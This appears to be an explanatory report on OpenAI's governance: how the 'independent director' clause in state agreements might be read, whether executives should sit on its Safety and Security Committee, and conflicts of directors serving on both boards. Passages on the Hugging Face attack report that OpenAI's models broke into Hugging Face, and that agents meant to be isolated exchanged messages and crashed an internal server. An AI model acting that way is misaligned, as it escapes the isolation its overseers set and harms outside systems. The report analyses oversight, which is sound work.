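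Under OpenAI's standard, a relationship or interest disqualifies a director if it "could compromise" her judgment. Nasdaq's general test covers relationships that would interfere with a director's judgment, and NYSE's covers material relationships. "Could" is a lower bar because it requires only a possibility. Read literally, the clause has almost no limit, since a director could conceivably vote differently because she owns an index fund or because her nephew hopes to work at OpenAI. Anyone applying it therefore has to judge how likely the influence is, for example by asking whether a reasonable outsider would expect the tie to influence the director.

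The memorandum leaves this judgment to "the determination of the PBC Board". Those words come after the ban on employees and before the clause on relationships and interests. The natural reading is that the board has discretion over a director's outside ties but cannot declare an employee independent. That paragraph of the memorandum does not state whether a director may vote on her own case or how much evidence the board needs. It also does not state when the board must review its decision, and a director's company could sign a much larger contract with OpenAI the week after the board cleared her.

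The standard's stated purpose is oversight that "reinforces accountability and mission alignment". The exchanges' tests are meant to establish directors' independence from management, which helps with accountability but does not ensure that a director would defend the mission when the mission requires delay.

Delaware's clause is paragraph 13 of its Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain attributes the same wording, including the reference to the board's determination, to both states' documents, so the states appear to have adopted one standard. The Delaware Department of Justice listed eight commitments when it announced the agreement, but the independent majority was not among them. The clause still binds OpenAI, but the announcement gives no guidance on how to interpret it.

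### What the agreements leave undefined

The clause lacks the details that make stock exchange rules predictable. It sets no sum above which payments disqualify a director and no period after which an old tie stops counting. It does not list disqualifying ties or define family. It also does not require OpenAI to name its independent directors or publish the board's reasons.

The clause has no look-back period, so it is unclear whether past jobs count against a director's independence. For example, before founding Nubank in 2013, David Vélez was a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that later invested in OpenAI. A three-year limit would make that job irrelevant. Without one, the board could still disregard it but is not required to, and the same uncertainty would apply to someone who had left an investor last month.

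OpenAI could use its own documents to fill the gaps. Paragraph 16 of the memorandum requires it to have robust governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies. These could include payment limits and a list of ties. Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines, so if they contain a strict definition of independence, OpenAI Group cannot weaken it alone. This protection is limited, because most of the people who would give the Foundation's approval also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

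### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a director who is not an employee or manager of OpenAI is independent. Supporters of this reading can account for the rest of the clause by arguing that the attorneys general left it to the board to judge outside ties, and that others should accept the board's judgment unless it acts in bad faith.

The history of the agreements supports the view that running a customer of OpenAI does not always disqualify a director from being independent. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and coordinated with California's. It was public information during the review that Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi had businesses connected with AI, and neither state required them to leave the board. In paragraph 28 of the memorandum, the California Attorney General stated that he was unaware of any facts contrary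 to OpenAI's representations, including its representation that a majority of the board was independent. If he had believed that running a customer always disqualified a director, he would probably have objected then.

Paragraph 25 weakens this argument because it rules out any understanding between the parties beyond the written terms. A private assurance that particular directors would count as independent would therefore not bind the state. A court might still consider what both sides knew when interpreting vague words.

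A practical argument for the narrow reading is that the head of a company that uses OpenAI's models has useful experience. She knows how the models fail in daily work and can recognise an implausible explanation from OpenAI's executives. She may also have reason to be cautious, since a bank, for example, can lose money, customers' data and its regulators' trust if it puts an unsafe model into its systems.

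OpenAI also sells so widely that a ban on customers could exclude a large share of business leaders. In November 2025 it announced that it had more than a million business customers. A retailer's chief executive could stop counting as independent because one department had bought a few chatbot subscriptions, perhaps without her knowledge. The agreements' mission-only rule also guards against self-interest, because it forbids directors to consider anything but the mission on safety and security issues.

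D'Angelo's record also offers some support. Being chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer company with its own chatbot service, did not stop him from voting in 2023 to dismiss Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That vote shows independence from management, but it is little evidence of how he would weigh a release that his company wanted. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the ice cream case, the Delaware Supreme Court likewise gave limited weight to a director's earlier vote against the chief executive.

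The narrow reading fits the text less well. If employment were the only test, the words about relationships and interests would add nothing, and courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect. The narrow reading would also have strange results. A Microsoft executive could be an independent director of OpenAI Group despite Microsoft's stake, and so could Altman's closest relative, whom both exchanges' rules would automatically exclude. Soon after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain warned that the board might adopt an "unduly narrow reading" and urged the attorneys general to scrutinise the board's decisions.

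### A middle reading based on exchange rules

Under a middle reading, the board would apply the bright-line tests of either Nasdaq or the NYSE, including that exchange's limit on payments between OpenAI Group and each director's company. It would then consider any other ties and record why each one did or did not matter.

This method overcomes the objection that almost every company is a customer, because it separates a few subscriptions from a contract on which a business depends. Directors, investors and courts already know how it works. OpenAI is considering a listing as early as 2027, Dina reported, and would then have to apply an exchange's definition anyway. Adopting that definition early would make it hard to accuse the board of inventing a standard to suit its members.

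The choice of exchange would matter most for small companies. A start-up that spent a large share of its revenue on OpenAI's models could exceed NYSE's limit but stay far below Nasdaq's, which would depend on OpenAI Group's revenue.

Large banks would probably pass both tests. A hypothetical bank with 50,000 employees would pay $30 million a year to buy each of them a $600 annual subscription. If its revenue were $20 billion, it could pay up to $400 million before its chief executive failed NYSE's test. A famous customer can therefore have a smaller financial tie, relative to its size, than an obscure start-up.

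However, the exchange tests were not designed to cover all of OpenAI's clause. A director could pass every payment test and still have most of her wealth in data centres that OpenAI's growth would make more valuable. The board could use the exchange's numbers to help find serious ties, but passing the tests would not prove that a director met California's standard.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading, business ties, investments and personal ties can end a director's independence even if the director has never worked for OpenAI. The memorandum's wording is the best support for this reading. It uses "could", which sets a lower bar than Nasdaq's rule, and it covers interests as well as relationships. It also names the mission as part of the clause's purpose.

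The mission-only rule is another reason to limit the ties that directors bring to safety votes, because outsiders cannot check whether a director has obeyed it. An independence standard that limits those ties reduces the need to guess at directors' motives.

The broad reading also leaves room for experienced directors who are not independent, because the clause requires only a majority of independent directors. On a board of nine, four members may have disqualifying ties. Altman takes one of those places, which leaves three for customers, investors or suppliers. The board could draw on their knowledge and still fill the other five seats with people such as retired executives, academics, former regulators and safety engineers from other industries.

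But the agreements set one limit on the broad reading. All nine members of OpenAI Group's board in September 2026 also sat on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation owned a large stake in OpenAI Group. If serving the Foundation counted as a disqualifying relationship, none of them would be independent. The parties cannot have meant that, because they expected some people to serve on both boards and provided for their training in paragraph 21 of the memorandum.

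The wording best supports a reading between the narrowest and the broadest. It requires the board to examine commercial ties and investments as well as employment, but it leaves the determination to the board, which may reasonably decide that a tie is too small or remote to affect a director's judgment. The board and its critics could accept this reading and still disagree about how large a contract or investment must be to compromise independence.

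### Applying the readings to OpenAI Group's nine directors

The main public list of directors' ties is in a September 2026 report by the campaign Not For Private Gain. It names Altman and five non-employee directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, the board's chair, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer according to the campaign. Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, both banks that are OpenAI customers.

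The campaign listed no commercial ties for the other three directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician and former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive.

| Director | Main position or tie | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading, if every listed tie disqualifies |
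|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI, with investments in its partners and suppliers | Not independent | Not independent | Not independent |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which uses OpenAI's models | Independent | Depends on payments | Not independent |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, an OpenAI customer | Independent | Depends on payments | Not independent |
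| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in an AI data-centre fund | Independent | Depends on any payments and on the board's view of the fund | Not independent |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Independent | Depends on payments | Not independent |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, an OpenAI customer | Independent | Depends on payments | Not independent |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | No commercial tie listed | Independent | Independent on the listed facts | Independent |
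| Paul Nakasone | No commercial tie listed | Independent | Independent on the listed facts | Independent |
| Nicole Seligman | No commercial tie listed | Independent | Independent on the listed facts | Independent |
| **Independent directors** | | **8 of 9** | **Between 3 and 8** | **3 of 9** |

The middle reading gives a range because the list contains no payment figures. To narrow it, the board would need to know how much each company and OpenAI had paid each other in each of the last few years. For Ogunlesi, it would need different facts, such as whether OpenAI rents capacity from companies in the fund and how much of any profit would reach him. The campaign describes Quora as a major customer, so the tie deserves attention, but a major customer does not necessarily depend on OpenAI. Quora has some ability to switch because Poe also offers models from OpenAI's competitors.

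The list also does not prove that the other three directors have no ties. Their share portfolios, friendships and other board seats could matter under a broad reading of the standard. The campaign's count is an estimate based on public facts, and new information could raise or lower it.

OpenAI Group needs five independent directors to comply. It has three whose ties the campaign does not question, so it needs to clear only two of the five disputed directors. The board might reasonably find, for example, that the directors tied to Nubank and BNY are independent because both banks spend little on OpenAI's products relative to their size and could easily replace them. It would then have an independent majority even if Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi were not independent. That finding would be much harder to defend if both banks were rebuilding their operations around OpenAI's models.

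Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the independence clause, but accepted that OpenAI would comply under a restrictive definition. The campaign was concerned that most directors had business connections that could affect their judgment when the mission and the company's financial interests diverged. Its evidence supports that concern but does not establish a breach, because the board may have examined the ties and found two or more of them harmless.

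The way the board votes could affect how much weight such a finding deserves. Suppose each director leaves the room while the others vote on their independence. Eight directors would vote on Taylor. One is Altman, and four have commercial ties of their own on the campaign's list, so a strict decision about Taylor could become a precedent against those four. Only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have neither a job at OpenAI nor a listed tie, and the other five could outvote them. The board could reduce this problem by letting these three review the other cases first and publish their advice.

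### The appointments of Vélez and Vince

OpenAI added Vélez and Vince to both of its boards on 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The OpenAI Foundation emphasised their experience leading large institutions through technological change. Vélez had built Nubank into a bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince had led BNY since 2022, after 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where his jobs included chief risk officer. Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

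Vince's background shows why a board might want someone with commercial ties. A bank's chief risk officer has to tell colleagues to give up profitable business when the possible losses are too great, which is close to what a director must do when a promising model has dangerous flaws. But the Foundation's announcement did not mention that Nubank and BNY were OpenAI customers or explain whether the board considered either man independent.

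Dina saw the appointments as the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that the company was preparing to go public. Directors with financial experience are useful to a company that will soon report to public investors, but they can also make the clause harder to satisfy, depending on how the board reads it.

Before the appointments, OpenAI Group had seven directors and needed four independent ones. It had six on the narrow reading, and both new directors also qualify on that reading. On the broad reading it had three, and neither new director qualifies. Because the larger board needs five independent directors, the shortfall on the broad reading grew from one to two. OpenAI could close it by replacing two of the disputed directors with people who have no such ties. If it kept all nine directors, it would need to add four independent ones, for a total of seven on a board of 13.

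### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI has described nearly all its directors as independent without explaining how it decided. Its page on the company's structure, which was written before Vélez and Vince joined, calls every member of the Foundation's board except Altman an independent director: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi and Seligman. The clause applies to OpenAI Group's board rather than the Foundation's, but six of these seven served on both. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, an article on the restructuring, compared this list with California's definition.

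OpenAI's list matches the result of the narrow reading, but the board may not have used that reading. It would have produced the same list if it had carefully examined every contract and found none of them serious. Outsiders could tell which approach the board took if OpenAI published the payments it considered, the limits it applied and its reasons for clearing each director.

OpenAI has also used the word "independent" in another sense. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the Foundation praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. This referred to his willingness to disagree with AI developers, which is valuable but separate from his ties to them. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. A three-year look-back would ignore that job, but the clause doesn't specify how long former employment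 should matter.

His appointment did not change the figures for OpenAI Group, because he joined its board only as a non-voting observer. A year after the agreements, the Foundation had 11 directors, two of whom did not sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's compliance. That left the same nine directors on both boards, and they apparently remained in place in December 2026.

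The board's reading also determines who can serve on OpenAI Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees, because the memorandum reserves all their seats for independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees existed or of who sat on them. On the narrow reading, OpenAI Group can choose from eight people. If every tie on the campaign's list disqualifies a director, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman alone would have to fill all three committees.

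## Why is it contested for executives to sit on safety committees?

The October 2025 agreements keep executives off OpenAI Group's audit, compensation and nominating committees but contain no such rule for the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). When OpenAI's board created the SSC in 2024, its members included Sam Altman and five of his staff. Critics of such an arrangement think that people who build and sell a model should not vote on whether it is safe. Others worry that a committee without them would not understand the model well enough to find its dangers.

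### How the SSC lost its chief executive

The two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that OpenAI had come to prioritize new products over safety. OpenAI then broke up the team.

OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC on 28 May. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it. The other five members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine members therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of them worked under Altman. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards, and it could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a vote.

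Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead a new team with the same job as the one he had just dismantled. This overstated Altman's formal role, since Taylor chaired the committee, but the committee was still reviewing safeguards that its own members were responsible for.

Criticism of OpenAI's safety oversight continued over the summer. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that their own governance structures could not overcome these incentives. In July, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was keeping its safety commitments and treating employees who raised concerns. Both letters were about OpenAI's oversight in general more than Altman's seat on the committee.

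In August Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the SSC. OpenAI (2024) emphasised his research on AI safety and on how reliably models behave under attack. A month later the board made him chair of a new version of the committee, with D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, who had joined in June. Altman left the committee, and OpenAI declined to explain why. The announcement named no employees as members. Delaware law would have limited employees' role, because a board can delegate its own powers only to a committee of directors.

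The committee also gained power. Fortune (2024) described the change as a move from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) was less clear about who could delay launches, because it gave the SSC this authority "along with the full board". OpenAI (2025) described the authority as the committee's own in February. Two months later, the company's safety policy let the SSC demand information and review decisions, but left reversing them to the board.

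### What the California memorandum lets the SSC do

The California Attorney General's memorandum settled much of this uncertainty. Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC within the Foundation rather than OpenAI Group, and requires the two organisations to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The state must receive a copy of the contract and any important amendment.

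Paragraph 10 bars the chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board but lets the chair attend all of its board and committee meetings. The chair must also receive everything that OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is below OpenAI's risk thresholds. These thresholds are the levels of dangerous capability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, if tests placed a model just below the threshold for cyberattacks, the SSC could still hold it back because it doubted the tests.

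An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because, when a release needs approval, a divided or undecided committee blocks it. The type of power also affects when an executive's vote matters. Suppose decisions need a majority. If a release needs approval, a committee of four that splits evenly blocks it, but adding an executive could produce a three-to-two vote in favour. If a release goes ahead unless the committee halts it, three members of a committee of five could order a halt, but adding an executive who opposed it would create a tie and the halt would fail. These paragraphs set no voting rule, so the effect of one extra member depends on the committee's own procedures.

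The limits of the approval right are also unclear. Paragraph 9 refers to powers that the board granted in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. It asked, for instance, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

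### The missing rule on membership

The independence requirement in paragraph 16 does not apply to the SSC, where the memorandum restricts only who can be chair. Altman could not become chair because he sits on OpenAI Group's board. But he is also a Foundation director, and nothing in paragraphs 9 to 11 prevents the Foundation from making him an ordinary member again. The rule for the chair does not mention employment, so an OpenAI employee who sat on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's could satisfy it.

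The gap also applies to directors who don't work for the company. If OpenAI Group's board decided that D'Angelo's position at Quora ended his independence, he could not serve on its audit committee but could still vote as a member of the SSC.

Delaware's agreement does not appear to add a requirement for the SSC's other members. When the Delaware Department of Justice summarised its conditions, it called the SSC "a critical decision maker" and included the rule about the chair, but listed none for the other members. Not For Private Gain, which matched the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph, also identified only the rule about the chair.

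Delaware's advance notice requirement may offer some protection. California is entitled to advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, which might not include a change of members. Delaware's summary refers more broadly to "significant changes in corporate governance", which could include the chief executive's return to the committee. Delaware's requirement would give its attorney general time to object, but it would not forbid the appointment.

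The unpublished written consent may also restrict who can sit on the committee. If it does not, the Foundation's board has chosen to leave executives off and can reverse that choice.

### The case against executive members

It would be a particular problem for OpenAI's chief executive to sit on the SSC, because he would be reviewing his own decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 policy for managing severe risks from its models, gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on whether to release a model, including whether to accept any danger that remains after the company has added safeguards. The SSC could overrule him, so as a member he would have to consider, in front of the rest of the committee, whether he had been wrong a few days earlier.

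Management can still control the committee's information when the chief executive is not a member. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the SSC on the evaluations of major models. They can decide which results to emphasise and how to describe disagreements among the testers. They can also influence the timing of briefings, and the committee is under more pressure if it hears about a problem two days before a launch rather than two months before.

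An executive can make these choices in good faith. If a model helped with a cyberattack in a handful of tests, for example, an executive might sincerely believe that the tests were faulty and leave them out of a short presentation. The directors would then have no reason to ask about them. An executive who sits on the committee can also answer the other members' doubts in private discussion, after the testers have left.

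Executives also affect the careers of the people the SSC needs to hear from. A safety researcher may hesitate to tell the committee that a release is premature if the person who sets her budget is listening. She may worry less about dismissal than about losing staff or being left out of the next project. Management can reorganise whole teams, too. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the group that assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

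### The case for executive members

Executives know things that outside directors may not think to ask about, such as which tests the staff rushed, which safeguards depend on untried software and which engineers disagree. The SSC's members serve part-time and oversee a company that has thousands of employees and technology that changes every few months.

Executives' knowledge of the company can help the committee choose safety measures as well as look for dangers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new monitoring after the attack, with a computing overhead of about 20%. An executive could tell the committee whether the company had enough spare capacity, how long the change would take and whether a method that used less computing would catch the same behaviour. Without such advice, directors might demand something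 that engineers could not deliver, or accept a weak measure because they did not know a better one existed.

Outside directors can also have technical knowledge. Kolter studies the robustness of AI models, and Paul Christiano, also on the SSC, helped develop the method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he hoped to contribute expertise. He also wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. An executive might share that view but would find it harder to publish. However, neither Kolter nor Christiano works inside OpenAI, so they depend on staff for current details about a model.

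Speed is another reason to include executives. If a released model starts helping people attack hospitals' computers, the company may have to restrict it within hours, before part-time directors can meet. But executives can act in an emergency without belonging to the SSC. The *Preparedness Framework* has a fast-track procedure in which an internal safety group works directly with the company's leaders. The SSC's votes matter more when a company wants to move ahead, and a delay of a few days may be justified then.

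Finally, executives have to carry out whatever the committee decides. A chief executive who took part in the discussion may understand a safety condition better and work harder to meet it, and would find it harder to blame the directors if the condition failed. These are good reasons to include executives in the discussion, but they do not show that executives need a vote.

### Audit committees, banks and Boeing

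After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred executives from listed companies' audit committees. Executives still prepare the accounts, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify them, but they have no vote on the committee that checks them.

The Act also gave audit committees their own sources of information. The committee hires the outside auditor, sets the auditor's pay and receives the auditor's reports directly. Employees must be able to send it concerns about accounting anonymously, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Without these powers, a committee with no executives on it would still have relied on executives to find out what was wrong.

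The SSC's public terms provide no equivalent of the outside auditor. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI decides whether a release needs outside testing, and it promises such testing only when it is "available and feasible". The outside experts' opinions go to a staff group. They may reach the SSC later, but the SSC has no stated right to choose the testers or receive their results first.

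Large US banks have a less strict rule. Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, requires them to have a risk committee of the board with an independent chair. The chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive officer. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The other members do not have to be independent, so an executive director can serve.

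The bank rule and California's memorandum both focus on the chair, but the bank rule is stricter. It sets conditions on the chair's past employment and family ties, whereas the memorandum requires only that the SSC's chair not sit on one board. The Federal Reserve also requires the bank's chief risk officer, who measures and limits the bank's risks, to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. This gives the committee a direct source of information.

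The difference between audit and risk committees partly reflects their work. An audit committee mostly checks whether statements about the past are accurate, and the people who wrote them should not judge them. A risk committee decides how much danger a bank should accept in future, which is hard to separate from running the bank. The SSC has to do both. It checks whether staff tested a model properly and reported the results honestly, and it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The first task resembles an audit, so the reasons for excluding executives fully apply to it. Executives have more to contribute to the second. But the bank rule is a weak precedent for giving them a vote, because shareholders and lenders usually bear a bank's losses first, while a dangerous model can harm people with no connection to its developer.

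Aviation is a closer comparison in this respect, because passengers bear the harm. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. At the time, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied largely on management to decide which safety problems to bring to it. Delaware's Court of Chancery treated both facts as support for shareholders' claim that the directors had failed to monitor safety, and let the case proceed (*In re Boeing*, 2021).

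In 2019 Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee, chaired by a retired admiral, Edmund Giambastiani, who was not a Boeing executive. Boeing also set up an internal safety organisation whose head reported to both the committee and the company's chief engineer, so bad news no longer had to pass through the chief executive. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it. An independent committee and a direct reporting line may make directors more likely to hear of a problem, but they don't ensure that someone on the factory floor will report it.

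### The safety decisions before a board's review

Directors never vote on most decisions about a model. At OpenAI, the main internal body is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a staff committee. It reviews one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release, according to OpenAI's 2025 policy update. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the comparable job to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The table compares the two roles under OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's October 2024 policy.

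| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the job | Staff members on one-year terms, whom the framework does not name | One member of staff; co-founder Jared Kaplan took the post in October 2024 |
| Who makes the appointment | The chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints the chair | The policy did not reserve the choice for the board |
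| Role in a release | Assesses the risk and makes a recommendation | Decides together with the chief executive |
| Who can overrule the decision | The chief executive can reject the advice, and the board can reverse his decision | The board, through its general authority over the company |

OpenAI's group has little power. Under the framework, leaders can decide without its participation, and it cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by withholding its advice. Its members also depend on the chief executive for reappointment every year. They can still make a reckless release harder, because OpenAI keeps a record of their decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If the chief executive ignored a warning, the SSC could later ask to see the warning.

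Kaplan, Anthropic's officer, had more formal power because he shared the decision with the chief executive. As a co-founder, he was also harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee. But a founder with a large shareholding is not independent of the company's commercial success. The policy required the two men to send any decision to go ahead, with the supporting report, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it, but it did not require the directors to vote. Employees could report breaches of the policy to Kaplan anonymously, and complaints about him could go to members of the board.

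The events before the Hugging Face attack show how a serious decision can be made without reaching any of these bodies. Not For Private Gain's chronology begins in May 2026, when an OpenAI team noticed that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Each step may have looked like routine technical work to the people involved. If nobody told the SSC, removing executives from it could not have helped.

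Requiring staff to report certain events would help more. For example, OpenAI could require them to tell the SSC within a day whenever a model gains unauthorised access to the internet, even if they think they have fixed the fault. The rule would have to describe the event precisely, because if staff can decide for themselves what is serious, they may again conclude that the committee doesn't need to know.

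OpenAI's public commitments to its internal safety group (SAG) have become harder to interpret. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The campaign Not For Private Gain called it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it does not make the SAG responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI (2026) had already stated that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. But according to the campaign, California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so a duty that appears only in the older one is easier to drop.

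After the attack, OpenAI began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. This moves scrutiny earlier, to the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened. However, the post says only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whereas the 2025 framework made the SAG responsible for assessing every release within its scope. The wording may be looser because this is a blog post rather than a policy, but it leaves unclear which decisions must go to either body.

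### Ways to use executives' knowledge without giving them a vote

The simplest compromise is for executives to attend the SSC's meetings without being members. They could explain the tests and warn directors about impractical demands, and the committee would decide without them. OpenAI already does the reverse by having Kolter and Christiano attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. But an executive without a vote can still shape the committee's discussion and discourage staff from speaking.

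Private sessions address that weakness. NYSE requires non-management directors to meet regularly without executives, and Nasdaq has a similar rule for independent directors, which applies even to controlled companies. NYSE also requires audit committees to meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. When meetings are regular, nobody has to ask for one. If directors met privately only when they were worried, asking for a meeting would reveal their distrust to the chief executive.

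The SSC could follow the same practice before each major release. An executive would present the case for release, answer questions, and leave. The committee would then ask the lead testers whether the executive's account matched their own and whether they would have delayed the launch. It would decide in private and record its reasons. In 2024 OpenAI promised the SSC regular contact with its safety and security teams but did not say whether executives would be absent.

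Private meetings are less useful if the directors lack the time to prepare for them. Not For Private Gain has urged the Foundation to give the SSC full-time staff and outside consultants, and in September 2026 it found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. Paragraph 13 of California's memorandum could help, because it requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

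Borrowed employees would have up-to-date knowledge of the models, but they would probably expect to return to OpenAI Group, where executives would control their pay and promotion. The SSC could reduce the executives' influence over them by setting their pay during the loan and requiring its consent before anyone dismissed or demoted them after their return. It could also hire a few people directly, who would know less about OpenAI's systems at first but would not depend on its managers for pay or promotion.

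The Foundation's board could combine these measures with a rule that bars OpenAI employees from voting as members of the SSC. The rule would be stricter than the agreements with California and Delaware, so the board could probably adopt it without renegotiating them. The board would also need to apply an independence test to customers or investors such as D'Angelo, because the rule would not exclude them.

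## Can the same people govern OpenAI's nonprofit and its business?

Based on public information, Sue Desmond-Hellmann is an independent director under every reading of the October 2025 agreements. But she is also one of nine dual directors, who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. A director with no harmful ties to managers, customers or investors can still owe loyalty to two organisations with different interests.

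### What a dual director owes each board

According to paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, someone who sits on both boards owes her duties as a Foundation director to the Foundation, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. As a director of OpenAI Group, she owes duties to the company and its shareholders, and on most matters she must weigh the shareholders' returns against the mission.

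The two jobs conflict most plainly when one organisation could gain at the other's expense. Not For Private Gain gives the example of OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not clarified whether its own contribution would be new shares or existing ones, perhaps the Foundation's. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the Foundation would lose $25 billion if it provided the whole 5%. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, all shareholders would share the cost, and the Foundation's part would be about $6.5 billion. The Foundation should therefore prefer new shares, while the other investors would be better off if the Foundation paid, and the same nine people would have to represent both sides.

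Delaware law does not relax directors' duty of loyalty to a company because they also sit on another company's board. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a conglomerate called Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two directors of both companies had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. They did not show the study to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the two men owed UOP undivided loyalty even though they were also Signal directors. It found that Signal had not dealt fairly with UOP's minority shareholders.

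A parent company that owns all of its subsidiary largely avoids this problem, because the subsidiary's directors can just serve the parent. But Microsoft, employees and other investors held 74% of OpenAI Group when the restructuring closed, so directors who sit on both boards owe full loyalty to both the nonprofit and the company. In *Weinberger*, the subsidiary's minority shareholders lost out, whereas at OpenAI the charity could give up too much.

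The court added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP's outside directors had formed a committee to bargain with Signal. A similar committee at the Foundation would need members who sit only on the Foundation's board. Until September 2026, the only such director was Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

### How far the mission-only rule removes the conflict

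Under the mission-only rule, both boards have the same goal on safety and security issues. A director who sits on both and votes to delay a dangerous model therefore does not betray OpenAI Group's investors, because the charter governing their shares contains this rule.

The rule covers only "safety and security" issues. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that OpenAI Group's charter does not define this phrase. For example, OpenAI Group might have to choose between using its computers to serve paying customers and using them for longer tests of a new model. The directors must consider only the mission if they treat this as a safety issue, but may also consider profit if they treat it as a budgeting issue. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, since a company might oppose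 a safety law because it would be expensive to obey.

The rule does not always favour caution either. A director who thinks OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could sincerely conclude that the mission requires it to release a powerful model first. Nobody else could distinguish that director from one who gave the same explanation but cared mainly about the share price.

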